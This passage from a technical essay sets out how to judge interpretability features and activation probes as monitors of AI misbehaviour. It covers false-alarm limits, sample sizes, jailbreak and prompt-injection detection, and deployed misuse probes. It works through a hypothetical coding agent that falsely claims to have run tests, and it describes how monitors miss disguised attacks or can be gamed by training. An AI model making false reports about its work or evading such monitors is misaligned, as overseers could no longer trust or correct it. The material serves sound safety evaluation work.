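| Transfer | Both error rates in a new setting, with the threshold unchanged | Detecting the quirks of one dataset | Detection |
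| Coverage | Share of a fixed list of behaviours that have an adequate detector | Judging an SAE by its best examples | Detection |
| Causal role | Change in the behaviour after removing or amplifying the feature | Taking a side effect for a cause | Discovery |
| Gain over simpler methods | What the feature adds to a linear probe, or to questioning the model | Paying for a tool that adds nothing | Both |
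| Blind audits | Success with and without features when nobody has told the auditor the answer | Hindsight | Discovery |

### Sensitivity at a low false positive rate

The auditor first determines how many false alarms reviewers can handle. If they can read ten per million responses, the false positive rate has to stay below 1 in 100,000. The auditor then sets the feature's activation threshold to meet that limit on a sample of harmless responses, and measures sensitivity on true cases that weren't used to choose the feature. Separate cases are needed because an SAE has so many features that some will match a few true cases by luck. If 100,000 irrelevant features each fired at random on 0.1% of responses, four or five of them would catch at least two of ten true cases.

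A strict limit on false positives can make a good detector look much worse. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of detector that read a model's internal state, using 12 families of jailbreak and four chat models. At a false positive rate of about 1%, the best detector was a linear probe on Llama 3, which caught an average of 42% of the attacks in each family, although its average AUROC was 0.94. On Llama 2, one detector caught 11% of the attacks in one family at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, so sensitivity is worth reporting at several limits.

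The harmless sample should come from the traffic the detector will run on. When Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on curated instructions, their linear probes flagged 12% to 26% of real users' harmless messages. Resetting the thresholds on real messages lowered the probes' average detection rate from 77–95% to 40–71%, depending on the model.

False alarms also add up over a conversation. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* points out that if each response has an independent 5% chance of triggering a false alarm, a conversation with ten responses has about a 40% chance of at least one. If reviewers read whole conversations, the limit on the false alarm rate should apply to each conversation rather than each response.

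### How many cases an auditor needs

Suppose a feature raises no false alarms on $N$ independent harmless cases. If its true false positive rate were $\alpha$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-\alpha)^N$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $\alpha$, the auditor needs this chance to be 5% or less, which means

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)} \approx \frac{3}{\alpha}$$

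| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |

A single false alarm raises the number of cases required from 300,000 to about 474,000. Even a feature that meets the standard can easily fail the test. A feature with a true false-alarm rate of 1 in 200,000 has only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 cases without a false alarm.

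The auditor can run the feature on ordinary traffic and read only the responses on which it fires, rather than all 300,000, because no other response can be a false alarm. If the behaviour is rare, nearly all the unread responses are harmless, and the few harmful ones barely change $N$.

Getting independent cases is harder, because an auditor learns little more from a thousand versions of one request than from a single version. In one test in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, the harmless data came from only 23 independent task templates. Even a 10% false-alarm limit requires 29 templates, so the researcher set no threshold.

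The same formula applies to missed true cases. If a feature catches all of 59 true cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5%. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% requires 299 true cases, all caught. Somebody has to find and label every true case, including those on which the feature does not activate.

Few features will catch every true case, so the auditor will usually need to estimate the share a feature catches, called its sensitivity. If a feature catches 80 of 100 true cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 71% to 87%, but if it catches 16 of 20, the interval widens to 58% to 92%. A small sample can still be enough to reject a detector. One monitor in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 true cases at the 5% limit, so its sensitivity is below 8% with 95% confidence.

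A feature can also have low precision even if it raises no false alarms in testing. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text-safety service, found no false alarms in three categories of English text. It calculated precision from the highest false positive rate consistent with the data, rather than reporting perfect precision. Suppose a feature with 90% sensitivity raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless responses. Its false positive rate could still be 0.3%, and if 1 response in 10,000 is deceptive, its precision could be as low as 3%.

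### Look-alikes, new settings and a fixed list

Hard negatives are harmless cases that resemble the behaviour. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes one way to make them for harmful requests. The requests in each pair have the same topic and a similar form, but only one is for something that would help cause harm. For deception, an auditor could pair a lie with an honest answer to the same question, and add harmless discussions of lying. The auditor needs to report the false positive rate on these cases separately, since ordinary traffic may contain too few of them to affect the average.

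*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes a detector that fails this test badly. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page. In two evaluations, a standard probe separated attacks from "clean twins", the same material without the injection, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.90. But at its default threshold, it flagged 80% and 70% of the clean twins.

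Raising a feature's activation threshold is sometimes enough to fix false alarms. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), SAE features chosen by an expert fired on 61% of hard negatives, but they fired much more strongly on true cases, separating the two groups with an AUROC of 99%. An auditor who treated any activation as an alarm would have wrongly rejected these features.

To test transfer, the auditor keeps the threshold fixed and tries the detector on a dataset, subject or model that played no part in choosing it. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes on 28 datasets at a time and tested them on the 29th. The best average AUROC was 0.918, compared with 0.998 on familiar data. Accuracy depended far more on which dataset was left out than on the type of probe, so testing on one new dataset isn't enough. Results for one model also may not hold for another. When Fomin left out a dataset of attacks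 on AI agents, his probe caught 99% of the attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and none on a small Qwen model.

Coverage applies to a whole SAE. The auditor writes a list of behaviours before looking at any features, much as Casper proposed fixing a list of edits in advance. If $s_b$ and $r_b$ are the sensitivity and false positive rate of the best detector for behaviour $b$, and there are $K$ behaviours on the list, then

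$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of behaviours with } s_b \ge 0.5 \text{ and } r_b \le 0.001}{K}$$

An SAE with adequate detectors for 7 of 20 behaviours has 35% coverage. The two cut-offs are only examples. A detector may combine several features, since one behaviour can be split across many.

Each behaviour should also have separate results for each of its varieties. Tehabsim and colleagues tested 16 combinations of detector and model. In 11 of them, the detector caught less than 20% of attacks at the 5% limit in at least one sizeable family of jailbreaks, despite an AUROC of 0.85 or more for that family. An average over families would hide that gap. Coverage also doesn't account for behaviours that nobody thought to list.

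### Causes, baselines and blind audits

Antoun and colleagues have a sensible rule for deciding whether a feature plays a causal role in a behaviour. They call the feature a causal handle only if removing it suppresses the behaviour, or amplifying it produces the behaviour on inputs that wouldn't normally lead to it. A feature that only detects the behaviour doesn't qualify, however accurate it is.

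An auditor who follows this rule should first check that the behaviour still occurs when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's activations, then repeat the test with random directions of similar strength. In Luikham's work on deception, even random directions stopped some fabrications, so without that comparison a useless feature could appear to control lying.

To measure gain, the auditor gives the feature and a simpler method the same limit on false alarms and compares what they catch:

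$$\text{gain} = P(\text{only the feature catches it}) - P(\text{only the baseline catches it})$$

Suppose that, out of 100 true cases, a feature catches 10 that a linear probe misses but misses 25 that the probe catches. Its gain over the probe is −15 percentage points. The feature might still be worth adding to the probe, so the auditor should also test the two together under the same total limit.

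Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared monitors with the simplest baseline, whether the model refuses. They set each monitor to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused. Across 15 models, monitors that read the activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the models refused 32%. But part of this gain came from refusals that the researchers' automatic phrase-matching missed. The gain also tracked the model's own decision about whether to refuse, so these monitors would be a poor check on a model that was fully willing to help.

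Activations from the end of the user's request depended less on that decision, but at that position a text classifier based on word frequencies ranked harm better than the original version of the monitor in every model. An auditor should therefore compare features against both a text classifier and a linear probe.

In discovery, the baseline is an investigator who can only question the model. The fairest comparison is a blind audit, an auditing game that includes harmless decoys. Investigators of equal skill should play it, some with the features and some without. Anyone tuning the feature tool should use separate models. An auditor would need about 170 independent runs with features and 170 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 35% to 50%.

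Results should be broken down by behaviour here too. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program, overall success fell from 35.5% to 30.9%, but success with one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, rose from 17 to 41 of 64 runs. Features could likewise help with some behaviours without raising the average. Blind audits also reflect the tool-to-agent gap, which no test of a feature by itself can measure.

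### What deployed probes achieve

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published error rates for probes that monitor misuse. These probes read raw activations instead of SAE features, so their error rates are a baseline for the features to beat.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. The test data included 33,132 short harmless prompts and 918 short attacks, and cybersecurity experts selected harmless security questions as hard negatives. The table compares the probe that the team selected with a simple linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge:

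| Test prompts | Error | Selected probe | Linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | Flagged | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | Flagged | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | Missed | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | Missed | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
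| Attacks disguised by a language model | Missed | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

The linear probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short attack among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens barely changes the result. The selected probe scores short stretches of text and uses the highest score. An auditor who tested only short prompts would have seen a modest difference between the two probes.

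To choose thresholds, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a hard negative. Even so, a false positive rate of 0.7% means 7,000 false alarms per million harmless requests, so the team recommends passing uncertain cases to a language model. Their 33,132 prompts were too few to confirm a rate of 1 in 100,000, because even zero false alarms would show only that the rate is below about 9 in 100,000.

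Anthropic's system also has two stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. A linear probe scored every exchange and passed 5.5% of them to a classifier that uses more compute, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. That figure includes any real attacks, so the false positive rate was at most about 500 per million. In an earlier comparison of probes and classifiers, the team set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of a public chat dataset, then tested the probes and classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get past Claude's safeguards.

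Probes that raise only a few false alarms per hundred thousand cases aren't yet normal practice. The published systems allow many more because a second classifier checks the cases the probe flags. A feature could also be used to flag cases for a second check in an audit, if it caught enough of the true ones.

### A scorecard for two features

Suppose a company wants to know when its coding agent gives users false reports about its work. The company has 100,000 reports, of which 200 are false, and reviewers can accept one false alarm per 1,000 honest reports. Two features look promising for detecting the false reports.

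The "unrun tests" feature fires when the agent says it ran tests it never ran, and its examples are easy to understand. The "overclaiming" feature fires on many kinds of false report, but it also fires on advertising and horoscopes in general web text, which gives it a low monosemanticity score.

| Measurement | Unrun tests | Overclaiming |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-interpretability score | 0.95 | 0.62 |
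| False reports caught, out of 200 | 24 | 142 |
| False alarms, out of 99,800 honest reports | 2 | 95 |
| Hard negatives flagged, out of 1,000 | 4 | 60 |
| Sensitivity on another company's agent | 9% | 58% |
| False reports on very hard tasks after removing the feature (normally 40%) | 39% | 22% |
| Extra false reports caught when added to a linear probe that catches 165 | 1 | 5 |
| Successful blind audits, out of 200 (70 without features) | 110 | 74 |

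The overclaiming feature is a much better alarm than the unrun-tests feature. It catches 71% of false reports, and 60% of its alarms are real. The unrun-tests feature misses 88% of false reports, and a lower threshold wouldn't help because the feature doesn't activate at all on the cases it misses. But the linear probe catches more than either feature, so the company should use the probe and perhaps add the overclaiming feature to it. The company already has the labelled cases that a probe needs, since it used them to test the features.

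For discovery, though, the unrun-tests feature is more useful than the overclaiming feature. An investigator who doesn't know about the false reports can read a few of its examples and see what to check. The advertising and horoscope examples wouldn't help them do that, and the four extra successes could easily be luck. But once somebody has found the problem, the overclaiming feature is more useful for finding its cause. If the company had chosen by monosemanticity score, it would have picked the unrun-tests feature, which is the right choice for a blind audit but the wrong one for an alarm.

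### Three objections

Training a detector may take fewer labelled cases than expected, which is important because the detection criteria matter most for rare behaviour, where such cases are scarce. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on one to ten true cases of spam or dishonesty, with either the same number of harmless cases or hundreds more. For the best probes, the extra harmless cases raised sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate by about nine percentage points on spam and three on dishonesty.

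In the spam task, doubling the number of positive examples with ones written by a language model helped the probes about as much as doubling it with real ones. Adding ten or twenty times as many synthetic examples as real ones made the probes worse, apparently because they learned the language model's style. Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that spam is a simple concept and that the result may not hold for subtle misbehaviour.

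A shortage of true cases is a bigger problem for testing. If a probe catches five out of five true cases, the auditor can be 95% confident only that its sensitivity is above 55%. Invented cases help only if they resemble real ones, which is hard to judge from five examples. The auditor should report the wide interval, which a high monosemanticity score doesn't narrow.

Another objection is that planted behaviours may not resemble natural ones. Evidence supports this, since features and similar tools have done best on models that learned a behaviour from documents describing it. An auditor should therefore plant each behaviour in several ways and report both the worst and the average result. The auditor should also put any natural cases in a separate test set, even if there are only a few. Planted behaviours tend to be easier to find, so a tool that fails on them probably won't do better on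 natural ones, but success on them doesn't show that the tool will find natural ones.

Finally, developers can optimise for any criterion once it is public. Tehabsim and colleagues showed how this might happen with a detector that compares each prompt with a stored set of examples. On Llama 3, it caught 0.2% of one family of jailbreaks. After they replaced some of the stored examples with ones resembling that family, it caught every jailbreak in the family, but its average on the other 11 families fell from 79% to 73%. If a public list contained only the first family, the detector would get a perfect score despite this drop.

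Using all the criteria together makes them harder to game, because lowering a threshold to catch more true cases also produces more false alarms on hard negatives. It would also help if someone other than the developer kept the test cases secret and replaced them regularly. A developer could also train the model until a feature stopped firing without removing the behaviour it is meant to detect, so developers should keep the features they use for auditing out of the model's training.

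### What monosemanticity is still good for

Monosemanticity makes features readable, which matters whenever a person has to interpret one. A reviewer who receives an alarm from a probe has to work out what the response contains, and a list of clearly labelled active features can help. The list should favour features that are reliable signs of the behaviour. A feature's usual contribution to a classifier's decision is its activation $z_j$ times its weight $w_j$. Fomin multiplies this by $r_j$, which measures how much of the weight survives when he leaves out the dataset that matters most to it:

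$$\text{adjusted contribution} = z_j\, w_j\, r_j$$

A feature with a contribution of 2.0 that keeps a tenth of its weight falls to 0.2. It then ranks below a feature with a contribution of 1.2 that keeps nine-tenths of its weight and falls to 1.08. On 1,000 prompts, this reweighting changed the list of the top 20 features 98% of the time. Nobody has yet tested whether reviewers find the new lists more helpful.

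Readability also helps an investigator choose what to inspect. Someone with time to look at 100 features out of 100,000 will get more from features whose examples make sense, and a monosemanticity score is a quick way to put those first. But when Tian and colleagues looked at features with high sensitivity and low auto-interpretability scores, they found that most were interpretable and that the low scores were mainly noise. An investigator should therefore also read some low-scoring features, especially those that are unusually active on the model being audited.
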